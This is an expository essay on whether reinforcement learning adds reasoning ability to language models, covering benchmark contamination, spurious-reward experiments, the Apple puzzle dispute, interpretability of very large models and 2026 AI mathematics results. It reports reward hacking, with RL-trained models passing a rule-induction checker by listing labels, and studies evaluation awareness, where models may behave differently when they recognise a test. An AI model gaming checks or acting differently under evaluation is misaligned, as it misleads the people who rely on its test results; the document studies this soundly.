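A language model gives every token a probability above zero, so in principle a base model can write any solution of finite length. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomically large $k$, even tokens drawn at random would contain a correct proof. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the chance of drawing a particular 500-token proof this way is 1 in $10^{2500}$. If "new" means that the base model had no chance at all, then no training ever adds an ability, and the question has no interest. (In practice, Yue and colleagues' sampling settings discarded the least likely tokens at each step, so some texts really were impossible.)

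Experiments can't show that a model's success rate on a problem is exactly zero. A model that fails 1,024 times in a row could easily have a success rate of 0.1%, and rates up to about 0.3% are compatible with that record at the usual 95% confidence level. Qu therefore asks whether correct solutions turn up often enough to find within a feasible number of attempts. By this standard, whether an ability counts as new depends on how many attempts are feasible, so two people with different limits can correctly reach different conclusions about the same model.

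Both sides can also be right about the same training run, because improvements at each step multiply. If a proof takes 30 steps and training raises the chance of getting each one right from 50% to 98%, the chance of completing the proof rises from about one in a billion to 55%. The base model could already produce every step, but it would almost never have produced the whole proof. That training added no new steps in this example is consistent with evidence that it mostly shifts probability among choices that were already likely in the base model. It also fits the finding in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) that training changes a model's outputs rather than its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

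A more demanding definition would also require the model to reuse what it has learned on problems that gave it no signal during training. The grammar and string experiments meet this definition, and the maze experiments meet it to a lesser degree. Most short training runs on standard mathematics problems have not clearly met it, and at large $k$ they usually lose more than they gain.

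## What can a benchmark score show about how the answer was reached?

Most experiments on whether training adds abilities count correct answers, as benchmarks do. But different computations can give the same answers to all the questions on a test, so a score alone can't show which one a model used.

Suppose a test asks whether numbers from 7 to 48 are prime. One program looks up each number in a stored list. A second program takes a shortcut and calls a number prime if it isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5. A third tries every divisor up to the number's square root. All three get full marks, because the smallest number on which the shortcut fails is 49, or 7 × 7.

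The programs give different results on numbers outside the test. For 49, the list has no entry, the shortcut gives the wrong answer, and trying every divisor gives the right one. But new questions may not expose the shortcut, because it is wrong about only three of the 52 numbers from 49 to 100 (49, 77 and 91) and would still score 94%. Someone who suspected this shortcut could ask about just those three, and it would score zero.

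Even unlimited testing can't distinguish between two methods that always give the same answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining an estimate of the sum with a separately computed last digit, and it gets the same result as the method taught in schools. Researchers found the difference by examining the model's internal computations.

### Leaked test questions

A model can come to resemble the stored list through contamination, meaning that its training data includes test questions or their answers. Developers pretrain models on huge amounts of web text, and most benchmarks are on the web. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points to GitHub repositories that contain benchmark problems alongside official solutions. Removing every copy from a large web crawl is very difficult.

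Researchers who have the training data can search it for the questions. Wu and colleagues used a test that works without the data. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and checked whether the models wrote the rest word for word:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, exact completions (%) | Llama-3.1-8B, exact completions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0 |
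| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| Minerva | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0 | 0 |

Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only 60% of the question, compared with 2.4% for Llama. In one case, a related Qwen model received only the opening words of a question about how many whole numbers $n > 1$ make $2^{24}$ a perfect $n$th power. It completed the question exactly and then wrote a solution with the correct answer, 7.

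An exact completion is strong evidence that the text was in the training data, because there are many other ways to finish the sentence. Failure to complete it exactly is weaker evidence that the text was absent, because the model could have trained on a translation or a reworded solution, which might help it answer without letting it reproduce the original.

Comparing scores on contests from different years can also suggest contamination. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) reports that people did better on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, while the models tested did worse. Leaked 2024 problems would explain this, but each contest has so few problems that a different mix of topics might explain it too.

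### Training with random marks

The best-known dispute over contamination began with a surprising result in *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025). Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training, and reinforcement learning with random rewards raised its score by 21.4 points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, rewarding a particular wrong answer by 24.1, and rewarding any answer in the required box by 13.8. The spurious rewards mostly failed to help Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse.

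Shao and colleagues thought training was bringing out a behavior that Qwen2.5-Math had learned in pretraining. The model often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, although it can't run the code. Its answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. During training, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%.

That habit can account for only part of the gain. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, a rise from 65% to 90% would have increased the overall score from

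$0.65 \times 60.9 + 0.35 \times 28.0 \approx 49.4$

to about 57.6, a gain of 8 points. Even writing code every time would have given only 60.9%, well below the 70.8% that the model reached. Something else must have improved as well.

It is also puzzling that random marks have any consistent effect. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes this effect to GRPO's cap on changes to a token's probability. If the cap is 20% of the current value, a token with a probability of 50% can rise to at most 60% before the cap applies. For a token at 85%, the limit would be 102%, which it can never reach. The cap therefore restrains unlikely tokens more than likely ones, and over many random updates the model may drift towards what it already tends to write.

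Wu and colleagues argued that Qwen's usual outputs on MATH-500 include memorised answers. To test this, they generated new arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps, which could not have been in the training data, and trained the same Qwen model on those with 5 and 10 steps. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance. Random rewards gave at most small, unstable gains, and inverted rewards, which treated right answers as wrong and wrong answers as right, quickly ruined its performance. Shao and colleagues' own results on AIME 2025, which took place after the models' training data ended, fit this pattern. Correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

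However, the new arithmetic problems differ from MATH-500 in other ways besides being new. Their answers are long decimals, so Wu and colleagues gave partial credit for close answers. The model may also have fewer useful learned patterns to apply to long calculations. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) raises the related objection that being good at a task is different from having seen the test. It identifies logic tasks on which models were already strong, with no sign that the questions had leaked.

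In another reply, *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that random marks also raised the scores of QwQ-32B and a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The Llama model's MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before the training run became unstable. They also found that GRPO's cap affected at most 0.2% of tokens in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and that removing it often improved the results, so the cap probably does not cause the gain. They suggest that random marks do less harm to models that already answer most training questions correctly.

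Chen and colleagues conclude that contamination doesn't account for the gains, but their Llama result is weak evidence for this because, as they acknowledge, both the base model and the teacher show contamination on MATH-500. Their better evidence is that a smaller Qwen model gained much less despite possible contamination, which suggests that leaked answers alone are not enough to produce the gains.

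*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) searched Qwen2.5-Math-7B for the memorised answers by patching activations from the version trained with spurious rewards into the original. Patching feed-forward blocks restored much more of the accuracy gained from that training than patching attention heads did, and the effect stayed high up to layer 20 before falling sharply at layer 21. Scaling certain neurons up or down strengthened or weakened performance on the contaminated tests. Llama showed no comparable pattern.

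This is stronger evidence of where the gain comes from than of what the gain is. Yan and colleagues treated questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterward, so they partly assumed what they wanted to show. The comparison with Llama has a similar problem, because spurious rewards barely improved Llama, which left little gain for patching to restore. The Minerva results are also hard to explain. Minerva was one of the two benchmarks on which Yan and colleagues saw the largest changes, yet Qwen could complete almost none of its questions in Wu and colleagues' test.

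Leaked questions probably explain much, but not necessarily all, of the gain on MATH-500. Gupta and Joshi (2026) still treat the explanation as an open question in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies on faulty rewards. Some of the gain may also come from better formatting, which accounted for most of the improvement in the short training run by Du and colleagues.

Training with random marks, which contain no information, produced a 21-point gain, so the 29-point gain can't all be attributed to mathematics the model learned from its marks. Whichever explanation is right, training with random marks is a useful control for any claim that a new method improves reasoning.

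### Shortcuts and altered questions

Removing leaked questions doesn't rule out shortcuts, because a shortcut can work on questions the model has never seen. To test for one, researchers change a question in a way that should make the suspected shortcut fail but not a sound method. Here is an invented example: "Ana picks 14 apples on Monday and 9 on Tuesday. Three of them are small. How many apples does she have?" A model that tends to use every number might subtract the 3 small apples and answer 20 instead of 23.

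Apple researchers made such tests well known in 2024 with GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turned GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. Changing only the numbers lowered models' scores. Adding one clause that seemed relevant but wasn't lowered them by up to 65%. These results came mostly from models without reasoning training, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

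A lower score on altered questions doesn't necessarily mean that a model had memorised the original answers. Replacing 14 with 1,487 makes memorised answers useless, but it also makes the arithmetic harder, so researchers need new numbers that keep the difficulty similar. They also need enough questions. On a set of 100, a model with a true accuracy of 95% will often score anywhere from 91% to 99%, so a drop of three points is hard to distinguish from chance.

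Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute found that reasoning models, too, can rely on "surface-level 'shortcuts'", as quoted in Quanta Magazine, and still do very well on a benchmark of visual analogy puzzles designed to test reasoning. A correct final grid did not show that the model had found the intended rule.

Gupta and Joshi describe a test of logical induction in which a model receives labelled examples and has to find a rule that explains the labels. The checker tested only whether the rule gave the right labels for those examples, so an answer that just listed each example's label got full marks. Models trained with reinforcement learning often gave such answers, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

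Programming tests have the same weakness when they cover too few cases. Gupta and Joshi report that adding about 80 times as many tests to HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, lowered pass@k by as much as 28.9%. SWE-bench Verified uses real software bugs, and for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from it, a program that searched for weak tests found a known wrong fix that passed. Passing the tests on those tasks isn't enough to show that the bug is gone, but this doesn't mean that models cheated on them.

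### The Apple puzzle dispute

Shojaee and colleagues, also at Apple, wanted problems they could make harder without changing the method for solving them, so they chose four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. With $n$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, but the same simple procedure works for any $n$.

Shojaee and colleagues gave reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini up to 64,000 tokens and took 25 samples at each puzzle size. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude was nearly perfect with 5 disks, which take 31 moves, but close to zero from 8 disks upward, which take at least 255. Near the point of failure, models began to write shorter reasoning traces even though they were well below the token limit. Including the solution procedure in the prompt hardly helped. They concluded that the models had not learned a general way to solve such problems.

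The most widely shared reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), written largly with Anthropic's Claude Opus. According to The Decoder, Lawsen later said he meant it as a joke and that it contained many mistakes. Some of its points are still correct.

One of these concerns River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat for three people, so their tests with six or more pairs had no solution, but they counted every attempt at them as a failure. This was an error, though it doesn't account for all the failures on this puzzle. Claude typically went wrong by the fourth move with three pairs, a version that can be solved in 11 moves.

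Another objection was that long solutions don't fit within the output limit. By Lawsen's own figures, this can't explain the main result. At about 10 tokens per move, the solution for 8 disks takes roughly 2,550 tokens, and the 64,000-token limit would only become a problem at 13 disks. He suggests that models stop before reaching the limit, and cites one that wrote it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. But with 8 disks, models typically made their first wrong move around move 50, and stopping early can't explain an illegal move. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reran the Tower of Hanoi with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models, and none of their answers were cut off.

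A third possibility is that small errors add up. If a model gets each move right with probability $q$, the chance of a perfect solution is

$P = q^{\,2^n - 1}$

With $q = 0.99$, this gives 73% for 5 disks, 8% for 8 disks and 0.003% for 10, so a model that follows the right procedure with occasional slips could appear to collapse. But a constant error rate doesn't fit Claude's results well. Even if "nearly perfect" at 5 disks means only 95%, $q$ must be about 0.998, which predicts 66% at 8 disks, where Claude scored almost zero. Claude's moves must have become less reliable as the puzzle grew. DeepSeek-R1 failed at about the same sizes when it always chose the most likely token, so random sampling wasn't the main cause of the failures.

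Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the puzzle for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They did so very reliably in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. The models could therefore state the general procedure, even if they couldn't carry it out step by step for 8 disks. But the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so the correct output doesn't show whether they worked out the program or remembered it.

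In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and supplied the current position with each request, so the model didn't need to write a long answer. It still began to fail at around 8 disks. On River Crossing, they used only solvable versions, and the model reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four.

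That result is less impressive than it sounds. With four seats, two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, so nobody is ever separated from their partner. Repeating this takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs but requires only one idea. Four or five pairs with a three-person boat were much harder for the model. The number of moves is therefore a poor way to compare the difficulty of puzzles.

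These models are now old. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results came from a quirk in how developers trained models at the time, and that models from GPT-5.5 onward don't have the problem. Subbarao Kambhampati instead thinks the Apple study exposed a limit on how many steps training had prepared the models to follow, and that newer training has moved this limit without necessarily teaching them the algorithm.

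A test that separates errors in choosing a move from errors in recording its result could help to distinguish these views. *LEAD* (2026) uses such a design for the Tower of Hanoi and another puzzle. The prompt includes the best strategy, and the model must write both the move and the new position every time. In one version, the model receives only the current position and produces one move, so earlier mistakes can't affect it. A model that succeeds in this version but fails on the whole puzzle can apply the strategy but has trouble doing so repeatedly.

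### Why a low score may not show inability

The same models did better in Lawsen's programming test, which changed what counted as an answer. Less obvious grading choices can also affect scores. Gupta and Joshi report that four settings of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the stored one. In another study, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. Changing the rule for extracting the final answer can shift scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points, more than the gap between many competing models.

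The prompt can have a similar effect. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen base models scored much lower on MATH-500 with the official chat format than without it, probably because they had never trained on that format. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the score it could already get without the format. Shao and colleagues found that even a prompt unrelated to mathematics could sometimes give this model a high score before reinforcement learning.

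A benchmark score also depends on the number of attempts, so researchers use pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct. Du and colleagues took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most likely token but got right after reinforcement learning. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 randomly sampled attempts at each.

A failure shows what a model did with one prompt, one number of attempts, one set of tools and one checker. A claim that the model can't solve the problem needs evidence that it keeps failing when these conditions vary. A claim that it can solve the problem needs less testing across conditions, provided that the checker is sound. One valid proof is enough to show that a model can produce it, though not how reliably.

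### When a model can recognise a test

A different problem arises if the model behaves differently in tests. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for the ability to distinguish tests from real use. They measure it by giving models transcripts of both kinds and asking which is which. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a 2025 study tested nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. On the ROC-AUC scale, where guessing gives 0.5, the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of models working as agents. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that even the best model did worse than a simple human baseline.

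These figures measure how well models can recognise a test when asked. They don't show how often a model considers this unprompted, or whether its conclusion affects what it does. Counting how often models mention being tested gives only a lower limit on how often they are aware of it. *EvalDetectBench* cites research in which models without reasoning training mentioned it less than 1% of the time, but their behaviour didn't clearly show that they were unaware of it.

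Researchers have therefore also looked at activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on activations from 200 prompts taken from real conversations and 200 from evaluations. The probes separated the two groups in every model tested, whatever its size or design. The difference was present in base models and became clearer after supervised training. Models with clearer internal differences also tended to mention tests more often.

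A probe that separates these prompts may not be detecting anything like a belief about being tested. Benchmark questions are usually neat and self-contained, while people's real requests often aren't, so the probe may be responding to style. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) therefore distinguishes a change in behaviour, a difference in activations, and a feature that actually causes the change. A model can have one of these without the others. For behaviour, it uses a simple measure:

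$\text{gap} = |S_{c_1} - S_{c_2}|$

Here $S$ is a safety score, such as the share of harmful requests the model refuses, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are two contexts that differ mainly in how much they resemble a test. If a model refuses 90% of requests in obvious tests and 70% of matching requests that look real, the gap is 20 points. Harmless requests serve as a control because their gap should be close to zero.

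This matters more for safety tests than for a mathematics contest, where a model usually has no reason to answer differently. It could still affect capability scores if a model had an incentive to do badly. A low score would then be even harder to interpret, though a high score would still be good evidence that the model can solve the problems.

Governments rely on such tests to decide how dangerous a model might be. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) draws on over 100 experts to review the evidence, at the request of the countries that attended the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. It uses "evaluation gap" to mean the difference between how systems perform in tests before release and how they perform in real use. Models that recognise tests are one cause of this gap. Contamination and a poor match between test questions and real work can also produce it,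 even when the model does not recognise the test.

### What well-designed tests can rule out

A benchmark score can't identify how a model reached its answers, but well-chosen problems can rule out some explanations. The simplest method is to use problems that had no known solution when the model was trained. In May 2026, an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in mathematics. It couldn't have memorised the proof, because nobody had written one. It may still have combined known techniques in a way that resembles other proofs, so the result shows little about how the model found the answer.

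Generated problems allow much larger tests. If a model gets 300 out of 300 random variants right, its failure rate on that kind of problem is probably below 1%, because a model that failed 1% of the time would have only a 5% chance of a perfect score. That is enough to exclude a stored list of answers when there are billions of possible variants, but not a shortcut that fails on one variant in 10,000, because 300 random questions would miss those failures 97% of the time. To find rare failures, researchers need to have a specific shortcut in mind and test questions on which it would give the wrong answer.

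Problems harder than any in training can test whether a model's method still works. How accuracy falls is often more informative than whether it falls. If a model solves 90% of five-step calculations and repeats the same procedure with the same error rate on longer ones, it should solve about 81% of ten-step calculations and 66% of twenty-step ones. Accuracy close to those predictions supports the idea that the model repeats a procedure. A sudden drop to 10% would suggest that its method depends on length, or that it has some other limit, such as losing track of earlier results. *BeyondBench* (2025), a set of tests designed to resist contamination, includes an example of sudden failure. A small Qwen model without extended reasoning made 22 correct moves in a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi, then made illegal moves and declared the puzzle finished at move 63 of the 127 required.

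Wrong answers can help distinguish between methods that give the same answer when they work. Someone who adds 36 and 59 by the school method and forgets to carry the 1 will get 85. A model that combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit could get 85 if its estimate were too low, or just as easily 105 if it were too high. Frequent errors of exactly 10 in both directions would therefore be evidence for the second method. As models improve, there are fewer errors to compare, and there are none if a model gets every sum right.

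## How far do these findings extend to the strongest models?

Researchers don't need to catch a model's mistakes to study its internals. But the reasoning models they have studied this way still make many mistakes, and the strongest models are mostly closed to outsiders. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. They warn that this gap could widen as models grow.

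These are some of the main studies that read or changed activations:

| Study | Model | Parameters (billions) | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 1.5 | GSM8K, MATH-500 |
| Park and colleagues | Distilled models | 1.5 and 7 | AIME 2024, AMC |
| *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 | GSM8K and two broader tests |
| Galichin and colleagues | Distilled Llama | 8 | AIME 2024, MATH-500, GPQA Diamond |
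| Bogdan and colleagues | Distilled Qwen | 14 | Competition mathematics |
| Venhoff and colleagues | Nine pairs of models | Up to 32 | GSM8K, MATH-500 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Olmo 3 and two others | 32 | AIME 2026 |
| *How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems* | gpt-oss 20b and 120b | 20 and 120 | Tower of Hanoi |
| Boppana and colleagues | gpt-oss 120b, DeepSeek-R1 | 120 and 671 | GPQA Diamond |
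| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Not public | Short prompts |

Most of the models studied have 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and most of the tests are now easy for the strongest models. The experimental conditions can also lower a model's score. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, the 7-billion-parameter model got 38.5% of GSM8K problems right, although DeepSeek's published figure is about 85%. A mechanism found under those conditions may not be the one that produces the published score.

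### Internal work on very large models

Ready-made tools mostly cover small and medium-sized models. The Jacobian lens, for example, identifies concepts that a model is ready to put into words. In July 2026, Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, offered versions of it for 36 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. *Qwen-Scope SAEs Unlock Actionable LLM Internals* describes a public set of sparse autoencoders for seven Qwen models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters. Researchers studying much larger models generally have to build their own tools.

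The largest open-weight model with published internal work from 2026 appears to be Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. Fireworks AI, a company that runs open models for customers, fitted a Jacobian lens to it. The fitting took 592 GPU hours, even with only 14 short passages of text. For the prompt "calc: (4+17)*2+7 =", the lens's top words included both 21 and 42 before the model wrote either number. In another test, the model copied out the same sentence about a painting twice, once while told to focus on a sum and once while told to focus on citrus fruit. The lens found arithmetic words in one run and fruit in the other.

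The evaluation used ten simple prompts. It shows what information the activations contained, but without interventions it can't show whether the model used that information. The researchers also used Kimi's own readouts to help choose the 20 lists of expected words. Applying the same lists to a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters was a fairer test, and 19 of the 20 matched. However, a list counted as matched if even one of its words reached the top ten at any sampled position and layer.

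Two other projects went further and changed what a trillion-parameter model wrote. In *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, Goodfire describes saving the activations of one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking over 3 billion tokens, about 33 terabytes of data. The company trained a sparse autoencoder on these activations and used its features to steer the model's chain of thought as the model wrote it. Saving the activations took six hours on ten machines with eight graphics processors each, and would have taken about 60 hours on one.

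In *Metacognitive Steering*, Karpf, Reth and colleagues (2026) studied Kimi 2.6, another model with a trillion parameters. They compared runs on the same scientific problem with different advice, such as to explore further or to settle on a method. The largest difference shared across the pairs reflected only the presence of an instruction, so they removed it before looking for anything more specific. The remaining differences were concentrated around four of the model's 61 layers. Steering at those layers made the model explore for longer and rule out ideas more explicitly. Nearly all earlier adjustable steering systems had used models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

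Size alone therefore no longer prevents researchers from reading or steering a model. But these projects don't explain a model's score on a hard benchmark. Goodfire and Fireworks AI didn't test for such an explanation, and Karpf and colleagues studied how the model approaches research. Their steered system found eight security flaws in Linux's Bluetooth software, but that result alone doesn't show how much the steering contributed and how much came from the underlying model.

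### What the October 2026 results rule out

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open mathematics problems, written by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on about 9% of them. It fully solved 63% of the 372 (about 6% of all the problems it received) and solved special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the 372 results (21%) are counterexamples, which refute a general claim with a single example, and the rest are general proofs.

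OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts for errors within a day of releasing them, as reported in Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech and colleagues count another 14 that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics.

As with the unit distance problem, the model can't have memorised these solutions. A forgotten paper may contain the answer to an obscure problem, but this is hard to believe for the 90 problems that also appear on an AI-compiled list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. The model could still have combined known techniques.

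One of the results seems to fit that description. In a 199-page paper, the model proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The positions of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Under the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved at the time, all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. Until then, nobody had excluded zeros from any strip of fixed width. The paper introduces a new sieve, a tool for estimating how many numbers survive a series of filters, but its stated contribution is making two existing methods compatible. Leech and colleagues also quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who wrote that nobody had imagined proving such a strong partial result without proving the full hypothesis. If the model only combined known methods, it found a combination that experts hadn't expected to exist.

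Another result looks more like a new idea. Hilbert's tenth problem is to find an algorithm that determines whether any given polynomial equation has a whole-number solution, and mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such algorithm exists. The same question remained open for fractions because nobody could define the whole numbers within the fractions using the required kind of formula. The model's 62-page proof avoids such a definition and relies on two other new results from the same release.

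Even a careful reading of the proofs can't show how the model found them. Karpf and colleagues point out that a scientific paper records the approach its authors settled on and leaves out the competing hypotheses and reversals. A model's manuscript likewise shows which methods the model combined, but not whether it saw early on that they would fit together or tried hundreds of combinations first.

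How much the model searched therefore matters. According to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI said most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation per result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert this to 1 to 20 million tokens, costing $100 to $1,000. They conclude that these results didn't need the swarms of 10,000 agents used for earlier ones.

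That is still enough for the model to have searched extensively. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, it could have made 100 attempts with 1 million tokens, or 2,000 with 20 million. If failures took as long as successes, OpenAI used about 32 hours of thinking for every problem on which the model made progress. The zeta function result didn't come from the standard procedure, so it may have taken far more than three hours.

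The number of failures matters too. In August, OpenAI had released solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on their main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that the company hadn't disclosed how many problems it had tried without success. Ten solutions from 20 problems would suggest a dependable method, while ten from 2,000 could come from many attempts that were each unlikely to succeed. The October release is better evidence of what the model can do because the total is known to be about 4,000 problems, though a 9% success rate is compatible with either explanation.

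The ability probably doesn't depend on anything peculiar to one company's training. In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI released computer-checked proofs of the same 1979 conjecture within hours of each other, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Leslie Valiant had conjectured that two classes of computational problem, VP and VNP, are different. Both proofs show that as a table of numbers grows, no fast method can compute a quantity called its permanent.

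### What outsiders cannot see

Outside researchers can't use probes, sparse autoencoders or activation patching on the October model, because these methods require access to its activations and OpenAI hasn't released the model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that researchers objected to the secrecy.

They can't study its written reasoning properly either. Only ten of the proofs came with OpenAI's prompts and summaries of the model's attempts. Leech and colleagues object to OpenAI calling these summaries "reasoning traces". Resampling experiments need the exact text of a trace and a model to continue it. A summary may mention the main failed approaches, but researchers can't use it to test whether dropping one of them would have changed the result.

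OpenAI's announcement describes the computation used and the number of problems attempted, but not the model's size, architecture or training. Outsiders don't have the base model, so they can't compare it with the final model to see what further training changed. They also can't check the training data for a crucial lemma or a proof similar to the one the model produced. Nor can they tell whether the model was trained on similar problems during reinforcement learning, which would make its success easier to explain.

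### What the laboratories have published about their own models

The companies that build the strongest models have access to their internals. Anthropic has published the most detailed account of a commercial model's internals, but that model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was lightweight and had no reasoning training. In late 2025, Anthropic still opened its interpretability page by saying of modern language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

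In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues published a study that used the Jacobian lens to look in Claude for something like the global workspace that some neuroscientists believe exists in the brain. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) illustrates the idea by contrasting planning a shopping trip, which people can describe and control, with adjusting their posture, which they mostly can't. The study found a limited set of representations in Claude that seem to play a role like that of the thoughts involved in planning the trip. As Bownds summarises the argument in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), Claude can report these representations and use them in deliberate reasoning, while most of its processing happens elsewhere.

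In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) locate these representations in a band of intermediate layers and see several close similarities to the human global workspace. Both are neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory. They discussed the work with Anthropic while it was still in progress, and it changed partly in response to their questions, so their commentary is informed but not fully independent.

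For mathematics, the study suggests where to look for intermediate steps that a model hasn't written down. The readouts from Kimi K3 make it plausible that such steps can be found in the same place in other companies' models. But listing the concepts available at each moment doesn't come close to explaining how the model chose a proof strategy. OpenAI's comment on the depth of GPT-6 Astra doesn't describe a mechanism either.

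### Can small models stand in for large ones?

With so little direct evidence, any account of the strongest models relies on extrapolation. Findings that follow from the architecture or the training rule are much safer to extrapolate than others. A model with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it writes a token, whether it has 1 billion parameters or 1 trillion. Training that checks only the final answer will sometimes reward bad reasoning, whatever the model's size.

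Large and small models share much of their design. Raschka describes Kimi K3 as essentially a scaled-up version of the 48-billion-parameter Kimi Linear, with one new component that also appears in another company's model. Kimi 2.6 follows the design of DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1. It uses only about 32 billion of its trillion parameters for any one token, about as many as the larger models in the table. Unlike those models, it can use different parameters for the next token, so an explanation of one step covers a much smaller part of the whole model.

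Some results have also held in other models. The probes in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* were only about 5 percentage points less accurate on the distilled DeepSeek model than on a Gemma model. Kimi K3's activations contained candidate rhymes before the model wrote them, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku's had. However, only the Claude study used interventions to show that the candidates affected the line.

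Numerical results are much less likely to carry over, because some of them change even between small models. Park and colleagues' tests of new attention heads and Du and colleagues' removal experiments both gave different results at 1.5 billion parameters than at 7 billion. There is little reason to expect results that can change with a fivefold increase in size to hold after a thousandfold increase.

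Early experiments on the full DeepSeek-R1 in Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* give another reason for caution. Steering failed when it began at the first token of the chain of thought, and worked only after a stock opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". For some features, increasing the steering strength also made R1 return to its original behaviour before its text became incoherent. Goodfire hadn't seen either effect in models without reasoning training, but it hadn't checked systematically. It guesses that R1 detects that something is wrong and corrects for it. If stronger models do this more effectively, a failed intervention will be weaker evidence that the feature doesn't matter.

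The amount of training may matter even more than size. Du and colleagues' main run was about a seventeenth as long as R1-Zero's, and a run that short would not have revealed the new shortcuts in the grammar experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues. Companies don't usually disclose how long they train their newest models. If they train for much longer, the evidence from short runs is a poor guide to how those models work.

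Models' answers tend to depend more on the written reasoning when a problem needs more computation. The share of useless steps may therefore be lower on open research problems than on the easy mathematics where it was measured.

Results that a model reaches with tools or teams of agents are harder to explain, because some of the work happens outside the model. If a model writes a program that checks a million cases, its activations may explain why it wrote the program but not what the program found. With many agents, a decisive idea may pass through several before one uses it. Anyone with access to the records of this work can read them, and they can show behaviour that a short mathematics problem would never reveal. Karpf and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 25,000 runs by scientific agents, in which the agents ignored available evidence in 68% of traces and revised their beliefs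 after a refutation in only 26%.

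## Can capabilities be forecast without knowing the mechanism?

Outsiders can't inspect the strongest models, but they can plot the models' scores over time. Most forecasts of AI capabilities come from such plots and use no information about what happens inside a model. Some of these forecasts have been accurate, so it is possible to predict capabilities without knowing the mechanism.

### From compute to scores

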